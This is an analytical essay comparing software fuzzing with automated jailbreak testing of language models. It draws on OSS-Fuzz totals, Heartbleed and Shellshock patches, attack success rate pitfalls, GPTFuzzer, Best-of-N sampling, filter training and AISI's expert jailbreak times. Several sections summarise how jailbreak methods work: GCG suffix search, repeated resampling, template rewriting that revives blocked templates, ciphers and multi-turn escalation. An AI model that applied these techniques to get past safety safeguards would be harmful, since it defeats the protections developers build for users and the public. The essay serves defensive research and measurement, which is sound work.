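These checks cover leaks, forbidden actions and loss of ability, but little of what jailbreak fuzzers mostly look for. Souly and colleagues sorted their forbidden questions into six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. In nearly all of them, the harm is in the meaning of the text. Malicious code is an exception, because a tester can run it on an isolated machine and see whether it works.

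Programs should be able to check for a larger share of possible harm as companies give models more tools, because more of that harm will then consist of actions. But somebody still has to specify which actions are forbidden, and this often depends on the task. For example, one user may ask an agent to delete a folder when deleting it would be a disaster for another user. An agent can also mislead the person it works for while staying within its permissions, and the log won't identify the misleading sentence. Petri looks for this kind of behaviour, using a language model as its judge.

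## Counting the finds: bug totals, success rates and what each measures

The usual fuzzing totals for programs and for language models measure different things. Software testers count bugs, while jailbreak researchers usually give an attack success rate, the share of forbidden questions for which an attack obtained an answer that the judge labels harmful. Unlike a bug total, which can keep rising for years, this rate cannot exceed 100%.

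### What OSS-Fuzz has found

AFL's early users reported bugs one program at a time, as with uudecode. Google's OSS-Fuzz fuzzes many projects continuously. In *OSS-Fuzz: Five months later, and rewarding projects* (2017), Google reported that 47 projects had joined and that the service had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. These included 33 in the office suite LibreOffice, 25 in the text pattern-matching library PCRE2, and 17 in FFmpeg. The service was then running 10 trillion test inputs a day.

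OSS-Fuzz has since grown to about 1,000 projects. The latest totals on its page are from May 2025, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has a copy of the project's description from August 2023.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Security vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | over 36,000 | over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

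The pace hasn't dropped, as the last two rows differ by 14,000 bugs in 21 months, or about 670 a month, compared with an average of about 450 a month before that. The pace can hold up even if the old code is running out of bugs, because developers keep changing their programs and continuous fuzzing catches new mistakes, like the FreeType overflow that it found within hours. People also keep writing fuzz targets, short programs that pass the fuzzer's input to one part of a library, and each new target lets the fuzzer test more code.

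Bug totals also depend on which records are counted. Gaynor (2019) pointed out in *Thousands of vulnerabilities, almost no CVEs* that OSS-Fuzz had found just under 3,000 bugs it classed as security bugs, but very few had a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. A count based on CVEs would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

### Why the next bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of finds grows with the number of machines. They ran the coverage-guided fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated additional machines by dividing the recorded times, so that a discovery made after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every new seed instantly, which makes the results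 optimistic.

Each doubling of the number of machines added a roughly constant number of new bugs, so each additional bug needed several times as many machines as the one before. But more machines could find the same bugs again much faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would have needed under a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The reason is easiest to see for a blind fuzzer. Let p_i be the chance that a random input triggers bug i. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

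```
S(n) = sum over all bugs i of [1 - (1 - p_i)^n]
```

The term for a bug stays near 0 while n is much smaller than 1/p_i and is close to 1 once n is several times larger than 1/p_i. Suppose a program has one bug that random inputs trigger once in a million runs, another once in 10 million, another once in 100 million, and so on. At 1,000 runs a second, the fuzzer needs on average about 17 minutes to find the easiest bug, 28 hours for the third and 116 days for the fifth. With ten times as many machines, the fuzzer would find one more bug in the same time.

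This pattern only appears if the bugs vary enormously in difficulty, with a few easy ones and a great many rare ones. Böhme and Falk call this spread a power law. In their simulations, it produced the pattern with 1,000 bugs but not with only one. If all the bugs were equally hard, a fuzzer would find nothing for a long time and then find most of them in a short time.

They illustrate how much extra computing power it takes to find new bugs with an imaginary case. Google's fuzzers stop finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so Google runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines should find at most five more. For an attacker with 5 million machines, they put the chance of finding one at about 15% or less. That figure seems too low. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about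 0.75 bugs per doubling, so an attacker with twice Google's machines would have closer to a one-in-two chance of finding at least one.

Real fuzzers follow this pattern only approximately, because their chances of finding something new change as their queues grow. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did in 45 minutes. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, coverage rose slowly and then jumped. Böhme and Falk ran AFL on libxml2 for three months and found two phases, each with its own steady rate. Security researchers who discussed the result with them concluded that improving a fuzzer helps more than running it on more machines, since better mutations or feedback can make a rare bug much easier to find.

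### Estimating the chance of something new

Even without knowing how many bugs a program has, a tester can estimate how close a fuzzer is to finding nothing new. Böhme borrowed the method from ecology in *STADS* (2018). Ecologists sampling a forest want to know how likely the next animal is to belong to an unrecorded species. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and each path through the program can correspond to a species.

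```
chance that the next run shows something new
    = number of paths seen exactly once / number of runs
```

If five paths have each occurred exactly once in a fuzzer's first million runs, the estimated chance that the next run finds a new path is 5 in a million. At 1,000 runs a second, the tester should expect a new path about every three minutes, so it is too early to stop. If there are still five such paths after a billion runs, the expected wait for a new path is about 55 hours.

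This works because the next run is in much the same position as a run removed at random from the million. The removed run's path would be new to the rest only if no other run took it. Five of the million runs meet this condition, so the chance is 5 in a million. The formula is called the Good–Turing estimator. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing devised it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

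*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the estimate to safety. If a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, because the first error would be something new.

The estimate doesn't give the number of bugs left, because a chance of 5 in a billion may come from one rare path or from thousands of much rarer ones. It also applies only to the fuzzer that produced the runs. A bug that one fuzzer would trigger once in a trillion runs may be easy for another to find, because the two generate inputs differently. Even for the same fuzzer, the estimate can be wrong if a new seed opens up a large unexplored region, as may have happened in libxml2.

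### What language models found in fuzzed code

In 2026 the makers of two browsers reported how a very different tool performed on code that people had fuzzed for years. Groß, of Google's Project Zero, compared two systems that search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep has a language model review each day's changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. The comparison covers April to September 2026, and the result depends on what Groß counts:

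| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's larger total in the top row includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's lead in the middle row disappears after Groß removes duplicates and reports that needed no fix. The bottom row is the fairest count, and the two systems are nearly tied there. Groß did not compare cost per bug, because nobody had tuned either system for it.

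The two sets of bugs overlapped by 25%. Groß says that his method tends to underestimate the overlap, presumably because developers fix a bug after one tool reports it, so the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, he estimated an overlap of about 60%. On either figure, a substantial share of the bugs could be found by only one of the tools.

Overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many bugs both tools missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Similarly, if two independent tools find 45 and 37 bugs and have m in common, the total is about 45 × 37 / m. If the 25% means 16 shared bugs out of 66 different ones, the estimated total is 104, so both tools missed about 38. If the overlap is really 60%, they share about 31 bugs and the estimated total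 falls to 54, of which both missed about three. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If both tools tend to find the same easy bugs, these estimates are too low.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives better evidence of how many old bugs fuzzers had missed, which can't be judged from V8's new code. Mozilla had an Anthropic model search Firefox's source code file by file, and Firefox 150 alone included fixes for 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, including fixes for bugs found by people and other tools, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

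One of these bugs had been in the code for an HTML element for 15 years, and another had been in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming XML, for 20. A third involved a table cell that spans all the remaining rows of its table. When a page added more than 65,535 rows, the row count no longer fit in the 16 bits that Firefox reserved for it. Fuzzers had missed this for years, probably because adding one more row runs no new code for most of the way to that limit, as with the slices in the FFmpeg bug that needed 65,536 of them.

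Mozilla's count is more reliable than most because the company built the system on its existing fuzzing tools and required the model to produce a test case that reproduced the bug. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's Brian Grinstead telling reporters that, for memory errors, "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". He had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total, most of them caused by the model changing some condition to make the bug appear, such as turning on a setting meant for testing.

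Other companies had similar increases. According to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026), a Chrome update in July fixed 433 security bugs, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and Google's own staff had reported 401 of them. By 2020, Google had already found about 16,000 Chrome bugs through fuzzing alone. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited did not rise, so the new finds were not just bugs that criminals were already using.

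These results suggest that fuzzers had missed many bugs, even in well-fuzzed programs. They don't contradict the exponential cost law, which holds for a given fuzzer, because a model that reads the code can find a bug that the fuzzer would almost never hit. Fuzzers missed some of the remaining bugs because they couldn't reach them, not because the bugs were rare. In Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023), a language model wrote a fuzz target for OpenSSL that rediscovered a known vulnerability in code that no existing target covered. Other bugs were of kinds that fuzzing handles badly, such as those that let a compromised web page process take control of the rest of the browser.

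Combining language models with fuzzing can also find bugs that neither finds alone. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports seven such vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark, found by pairing language models with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs. The model can construct a valid archive or document with a suspicious part inside it, and the fuzzer then tries many variations.

### What an attack success rate counts

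For language models, researchers rarely report a total like Mozilla's 271. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the word "attack" in "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is the share of goals that the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal is usually one forbidden question, and an attacker may make hundreds of attempts at each.

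Goel and colleagues' results show that the success rate is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. They took the templates their fuzzer had produced for GPT-4o and tried them, unchanged, on 100 new questions. Together the templates broke 97 questions, the best five broke 92, and the best one alone broke 69. The successes may therefore come from five weaknesses, or from a single weakness that most of the templates exploit in different words. On the other five models that Goel and colleagues tested, the best single template broke 75 to 91% of the questions.

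The success rate rises with the number of attempts. Against an older version of GPT-4, one fuzzer had a success rate of 80% with 4,000 queries and needed about 8,000 to reach 100%.

Published comparisons of success rates often ignore how many attempts each attack makes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared two attacks on a Llama-2 model. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the question, succeeded on 31% of questions. Generation Exploitation, which asks the unmodified question repeatedly while varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89%. But GCG generated one answer per question, while Generation Exploitation generated 392 and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. Even if each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392,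 or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports survival after two years for a new drug and after three years for the old one. A larger trial would not fix the problem, because the two numbers measure different things. GCG had tried up to 500 strings for each question during its search, so it would have been fairer to measure how often at least one of 392 of those strings succeeded.

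The question set matters as much. Researchers reviewed 160 "harmful" questions written for another study to break companies' usage rules. Some asked for tips on using dating apps for adults or how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which no reasonable reading of the rules would prohibit. They judged that only one of ten questions about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Models answered 31 to 52% of the 160 questions without any attack, so a high success rate on this set partly reflects how mild the questions are.

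Judge error can also reverse a comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. In one of their examples, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46% and makes the second model look safer.

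Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, with the same kind of goal and the same way of counting attempts. The measurements must also be accurate, which requires questions that are truly harmful and a judge whose errors researchers have checked separately for each model and each attack. Papers often omit the information readers need to check this. These conditions apply only to comparisons of rates, and a tester who wants to know whether a model can fail at all needs just one verified example.

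### How success grows with attempts

Let q_i be the chance that one attempt at question i succeeds. After K independent attempts, the expected success rate is the average over the questions of 1 − (1 − q_i)^K. This is Böhme and Falk's formula again, with questions in place of bugs and the result divided by the number of questions. The spread of the chances therefore matters as much as their average. Here are three imaginary models, each with a success rate of 20% on the first attempt:

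| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 20% chance | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% of questions always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of questions have an 80% chance, 40% have a 10% chance, 40% never succeed | 20% | 46% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful questions to Llama-2 models under 49 settings. The first-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because many questions went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

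They also asked a Llama-2 model each of the 160 mild questions 50 times with very random sampling and no jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, the judge rated at least one answer harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88%, though with a different judge, and most were below 60%. Researchers who allow many attempts should therefore show that a new jailbreak beats repeating the question. The 83% may be too high, because many of the questions were harmless and a judge's false alarms add up over 50 attempts.

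"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" (December 2024) studied the growth over a much wider range. The success rate followed a power law over several orders of magnitude in the number of attempts, so a short test could forecast the result of a long one. Roughly, once the attack has broken most questions, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unbroken share by the same factor. If that factor is one half, an attack that has left 20% unbroken after 100 attempts will leave 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. The unbroken share would shrink much faster if all the questions had the same chance of success, so the slow decline is evidence that some questions are far harder to break than others, just as some bugs are far harder to find.

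Researchers at Anthropic applied a similar idea in 2025 to failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, they estimated how likely the model was to produce a particular bad output, even when the chance was far too small to show up in ordinary sampling. They then used the highest of these chances to forecast the chance for the worst prompt among many more. The Good–Turing estimate can't do this because it only covers what the next run will show. Both methods assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, but an attacker looking for failures will choose different ones.

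### What counts as one jailbreak

Software developers can count bugs by treating a bug as roughly whatever one fix removes. Groß used this unit when he counted only vulnerabilities that had led to a code change. AFL's "unique crashes" are a cruder substitute. A jailbreak has no equivalent line of code to correct, so researchers have to choose a rule for grouping jailbreaks.

Goel and colleagues count the templates that broke at least one question. For GPT-4o, their fuzzer found 38 and GPTFuzzer found 8. Many templates are rewrites of others, so this is a count of wordings. The count can also rise while the success rate, the share of questions broken, falls. Removing a warm-up stage, in which the fuzzer first tries its original templates unchanged, raised the count from 38 to 43 but lowered the success rate from 98% to 93%.

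Without a grouping rule, no one can estimate how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose that a fuzzer has collected 200 successful prompts, and a tester applies the Good–Turing formula to them. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Two prompts are the same jailbreak if they share | Groups found | Groups seen once | Chance that the next success is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact wording | 200 | 200 | 100% |
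| The human-written template they came from | 30 | 8 | 4% |
| A style of attack, from a list of ten | 9 | 1 | 0.5% |

The fuzzer has covered very little under the strictest rule and nearly everything under the loosest, but the second result holds only because the list has just ten styles. A list of 50 would give a different result for the same prompts. The count of filled cells in Rainbow Teaming's grid also depends on how many categories the grid has.

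The formula also suits jailbreak fuzzers poorly because it assumes that each run is an independent draw from the same source, whereas GPTFuzzer gives priority to rewriting templates that have already succeeded. Its successes will resemble one another, so the formula will underestimate how many remain to be found.

The closest equivalent to a software bug would be a group of jailbreaks that all stop working after the same repair. A tester can group jailbreaks this way only after someone has retrained the model, and the groups may depend on the retraining method.

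### Dense failures or weak tests

Success rates near 100% have two possible explanations. The tests may be too easy, because the questions are mild, the judges are lenient or the models are old. Or jailbreaks may be dense, meaning that a short search from almost any starting point will find one. In mathematics, "dense" has a stricter meaning: a set of numbers is dense if there is another member between any two of them, as with fractions. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses whether software vulnerabilities could be dense in this stricter sense, in which case finding and fixing any number of them would never use them up.

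The effort per find suggests that failures are denser in language models than bugs are in conventional software. OSS-Fuzz found about 1,000 bugs in its first five months. Even at 10 trillion inputs a day, which is more than it ran, that is about 1.5 trillion inputs per bug. Goel and colleagues' fuzzer needed 20 queries per broken question on GPT-4o. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a bug total leaves out duplicates. But even if all 38 templates exploit one weakness, the fuzzer found it within 4,000 queries, so differences in how finds are grouped can't explain the gap.

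The comparison is unfair in another way, though, because Goel and colleagues' fuzzer starts from jailbreaks that people had already written, so part of the work took place before the count began. This is more like starting AFL from files that crashed an earlier version of the program.

A lenient classifier probably explains less of the difference. Goel and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier for both fuzzers. GPTFuzzer sent GPT-4o about 4,000 queries, an average of 20 per question, and the classifier never flagged an answer for 144 of the 200 questions, so it can't have been flagging many ordinary refusals. For their own fuzzer, it flagged at least one answer to all but four questions. False alarms could account for the difference only if their fuzzer's templates produced answers that are harder to judge. That is possible, and people would have to read the flagged answers to find out.

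A more serious objection is that most of the success rates above come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones can take far more effort to break. The evidence for density is therefore good for those older models but weak for the strongest models of late 2026. A rate of 98 or 100% is also of little use for tracking change, since it can stay the same while a model becomes ten times harder to attack. Queries per success, measured on a fixed set of questions with a judge checked for accuracy, would show the difference.

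## What a repair removes: patching a bug and retraining a model

In software, one repair usually removes a bug completely, however many inputs triggered it. The fix for Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that leaked server memory, is a good example. A heartbeat message consists of one byte for its type, two bytes for the stated length of its text, the text itself and at least 16 bytes of padding. The patch of April 2014 added a check that amounts to this:

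```
if (1 + 2 + stated_length + 16 > received_length)
    discard the message
```

A message with one byte of text is 20 bytes long. If its stated length is 65,535 bytes, the left side of the check comes to 65,554 and the server discards the message. The same line rejects all 65,534 stated lengths that are too large for that message, and does the same for messages of every other size. A fuzzer may have saved thousands of files that trigger the bug, but the developer needs only one of them to write this fix.

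The developer then runs the patched program on the saved file to check the fix, and keeps the file as a regression test to rerun after every later change in case someone brings the bug back. The test needs the same oracle as the fuzzer. Heartbleed, for example, doesn't crash a server, so without AddressSanitizer even the unpatched version would pass.

Some projects keep far more than the inputs that caused crashes. SQLite's developers store a few thousand interesting inputs, out of the hundreds of millions tried over years of fuzzing, and rerun them as part of the ordinary test suite. Many of these inputs never crashed anything, but together they reach a lot of the code, so a new mistake in that code has a fair chance of showing up within minutes.

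### Incomplete fixes, copies and new code

Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command shell that became public in September 2014, is a well-known case of a patch that stopped the original attack but left the fault in place. Bash could receive functions through environment variables, which are named values that one program passes to another, and it ran any commands that came after the function. Some web servers put parts of a visitor's request into these variables, so visitors could run commands on the server.

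The first patch made Bash stop at the end of the function. The original attack no longer worked, so a regression test based on it would have passed. But Bash still parsed any variable that looked like a function, and its parser had other faults. Tavis Ormandy got past the patch within a day, and Zalewski found two more ways in with the help of AFL. A broader patch then made Bash accept functions only from variables with special names that a web visitor can't choose, so web attackers could no longer exploit the parser's remaining faults.

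A fix also doesn't correct other copies of the same mistake. The same check was missing from a second version of OpenSSL's heartbeat code, used for connections that can lose data. The developers knew about both versions and patched them together. Nobody could have done that for eqn and dash, two unrelated programs that contain the same error with signed bytes.

Later changes can undo a fix too. In 2006 the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, fixed a bug that depended on the timing of two events. An edit in October 2020 accidentally removed part of the fix, and the security company Qualys discovered the mistake only in 2024. Qualys estimated that an attacker would need about 10,000 attempts on average to get the timing right, so a test that replayed the attack once would almost certainly have passed.

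Patches have these limits, but in each case a programmer could read the code, see which inputs the patch covered, and explain why it missed the others.

### Repairing a model

A developer who learns of a jailbreak has two main options. One is to add it to the training data, paired with a refusal, and train the model further. The other is to add a filter, usually a smaller model that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Many developers do both.

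Further training shifts the model's parameters slightly to make a refusal more likely after this prompt, rather than adding a line of code as OpenSSL did. The shift also changes the model's responses to other prompts, by amounts that nobody can determine by inspecting the parameters. It will stop only some related jailbreaks, and it may make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack. A filter leaves the model unchanged and is quicker to update, but which prompts it covers is just as uncertain.

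Checking the repair also takes more work. A patched program treats the saved file the same way every time, so one replay is normally enough. A model's output is partly random, so if a jailbreak still works in 1% of attempts after the repair, ten replays will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester needs roughly 300 replays, all of which fail, to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, and that covers only one wording of the attack.

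A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, which most software makers can't do. When Google fixed libwebp, every browser and program that contained the library had to ship its own update, and users had to install it. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this advantage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers can't patch these models after release. Users can also switch off any filters and cheaply train the refusals away.

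### Restarting from templates that had failed

The earliest fuzzing evidence on how far such repairs generalise comes from GPTFuzzer in 2023. To motivate the tool, Yu and colleagues chose one example, a template that OpenAI's update had blocked but that worked again with some extra text at its start. The update did help in general, as they found the newer version of ChatGPT more resistant to jailbreaks than the old one. OpenAI had not disclosed exactly what it changed, so they observed these effects from outside.

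They also restarted the fuzzer on Llama-2-7B-Chat from different subsets of their 77 templates, including the 47 that had failed on every question. The first two columns of results are for attacking the 46 hardest questions one at a time, with up to 500 queries each. The last two are for attacking 100 questions together, with 50,000 queries.

| Starting templates | Hard questions broken, of 46 | Average queries per hard question | Best single template, 100 questions | Best five together |
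|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

With the small budget, starting from failed templates was much worse, though it still produced jailbreaks for 21 questions. With the large budget, the choice of starting templates made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that rewriting made the failed templates work either because they contain working ideas that are too weak on their own, or because Meta had trained the model against those particular texts.

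The figure of 21 is somewhat suspect because a very small judge error could produce it. If every query has the same chance of success, breaking 21 of 46 questions within 500 queries each implies a chance of about 0.12%, or one in 800. A classifier that mistook one refusal in 800 for a jailbreak would give the same result without any real jailbreaks. The results in the last two columns are harder to explain that way. Stray errors can't explain a single template succeeding on 53 of 100 questions, although the judge could still be misreading the kind of answer that the template produces.

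They repeated the large test on ChatGPT, where only three of the 77 templates had failed on every question. Starting from those three, the fuzzer produced a template that the judge marked as successful on all 100 questions. On Vicuna-7B, an open model, only one template had failed on every question. One of its descendants alone got answers to about 40% of the questions, and five together got answers to over 65%.

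The experiment provides limited evidence about repairs because nobody outside Meta knew which templates the company had trained against. It does show that one template's failure is weak evidence that similar templates will fail. In OpenSSL, by contrast, the new check that stops one oversized message stops the rest too.

One developer's repair also leaves other developers' models exposed to the same templates. Yu and colleagues ran the fuzzer on three models at once, then tested its five best templates on models it had never queried. For over 90% of new questions, at least one of the five worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The rate for GPT-4 was over 60%.

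They doubted that either repair would be enough. They argued that a blocklist of templates would never be complete and might block legitimate prompts, and that training against known templates is expensive and can't cover undiscovered ones. They admitted that a simple keyword filter might stop many of their own attacks, because the fuzzer rewrites the template but leaves the forbidden question in plain words.

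### Training a filter on one example

Defenders can also use rewriting. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accepted that new jailbreaks will keep appearing and asked how much a developer can block after seeing very few of them. They used six families of attack, including PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, requests in cipher, and Crescendo, which leads a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. Their most effective method works like this:

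1. Take one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 prompts per family in the same style, about other harmful subjects. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation.
3. Train an input filter on these prompts together with ordinary user requests.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.

They tested it on attacks of the same form with new questions, and on altered forms of each attack. In the cipher family, for example, the altered form used an encoding that the filter had no examples of. The averages cover GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

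After one example per family, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same form and more than 15 on altered forms. The filter therefore generalized beyond the one prompt it started from in each family, but its protection was much weaker against the altered forms.

Another of the five methods fitted its repair too closely to the known examples. It had a language model write text patterns that match the known jailbreaks, and blocked any prompt that fitted one. This cut the success of attacks in the same form by a factor of more than 15, but the defense weakened much more than the trained filter did when the attacks were altered. Similarly, Bash's first patch stopped the reported attack but left other routes open.

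Most of the trained filter's generalisation came from the generated prompts. When the training set contained only repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%. With 1,000 attempts to generate new variants of each jailbreak family, it was about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the prompts helped less, and not consistently.

The study does not test two cases that matter for comparing this with a software patch. Every altered attack belonged to a family the filter had already seen, so the 93.6% does not measure how the filter would handle a seventh, unfamiliar family. The test attacks also came from fixed sets, whereas a fuzzer would keep searching against the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may design around it.

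Retrying reduces the benefit further. Suppose an altered attack worked on 30% of attempts before the repair and works on 2% afterwards, a 15-fold drop. An attacker who used to need about three attempts on average now needs 50. That may stop a casual user, and it gives the developer more chances to notice the attack and ban the account. It wouldn't stop a program with GPTFuzzer's budget of 500 queries per question.

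The method also assumes that someone spots the first jailbreak. Peng and colleagues had a judge label the answers afterwards, so a jailbreak that the judge misses never becomes training data. They add that responding after the fact suits failures that each do little harm, but may be inadequate where one answer could cause a disaster.

In 2025 Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers around forbidden subjects instead of observed attacks. A language model wrote training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and Anthropic used them to train filters for both prompts and answers. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This approach should generalise better to new attack styles, because a filter on the answers can detect forbidden chemistry whichever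 trick produced it, but the filters cover only the subjects on the list.

### How long an expert needs

The effort needed to find a new jailbreak is the most direct measure of what all these repairs achieve. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. Its December 2025 report compares two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and over seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

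| System | Subject of requests | Expert time for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One system, two subjects (Davies) | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| One system, two subjects (Davies) | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

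The expert used an already public jailbreak on the first system but had to invent one for the second. Some of the 40-fold difference therefore comes from blocking publicly known attacks, the simplest kind of repair. AISI credits the progress to added layers of defence: training models to reason about safety rules, filters that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. The comparison covers only two systems and can't separate these effects.

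The middle rows come from a talk by AISI's Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*. They show that the gains don't carry over to subjects a company has defended less. Davies also reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

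The experts who set these times had unusual help. OpenAI reports that it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. An outsider would have none of this and could lose their account while trying, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

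Results from 2026 don't show a steady rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The cyber result isn't directly comparable with the biological ones, because companies need to allow much more legitimate work in computer security.

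For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. This comes from a summary by the security company Penligent of the model's system card, the safety document published with its release. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A software developer told to expect similar bugs after each patch would suspect that the patches were too narrow.

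In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, along with filters that read the model's activations and better coverage of jailbreaks found by automated testing.

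If the test set consists mainly of jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew, then the 91.5% is like a regression suite result. It measures how well old repairs hold, but is little help in estimating how long the next attack will take to find. The number of hours experts need to find an attack on Astra would be a better measure of that.

### Moving failures or raising their price

On one view, repairing a model only shifts its failures to other inputs. A blocked template works again with a new opening, the next round of testing finds another universal jailbreak, and testers can still get past the safeguards in ten minutes on a subject the developer neglected. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders have broken even leading defences within hours of release, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

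The other view is that each repair makes the next failure more expensive to find, as patches do in software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tries to measure that cost in dollars. It reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions, using requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

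GPT-5.6 is also the model that AISI broke in every round. The two results are consistent if $14,000 is a lower limit that a better-informed team can pass, and if OpenAI had blocked the attacks from AISI's rounds before FAR.AI tested the released model. The hundredfold spread is good evidence that defences change the cost of an attack. But it compares companies, so it doesn't show what any individual repair added.

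The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of repair. Judging by GPTFuzzer's results and AISI's repeated finds, blocking one observed jailbreak seems to shift the failure to similar prompts. Training on a thousand generated variants, or adding a filter that checks every answer, considerably increases the effort an attack takes within the subjects the repair covers. AISI's 40-fold increase and the FAR.AI figures would be hard to explain if repairs only moved failures elsewhere.

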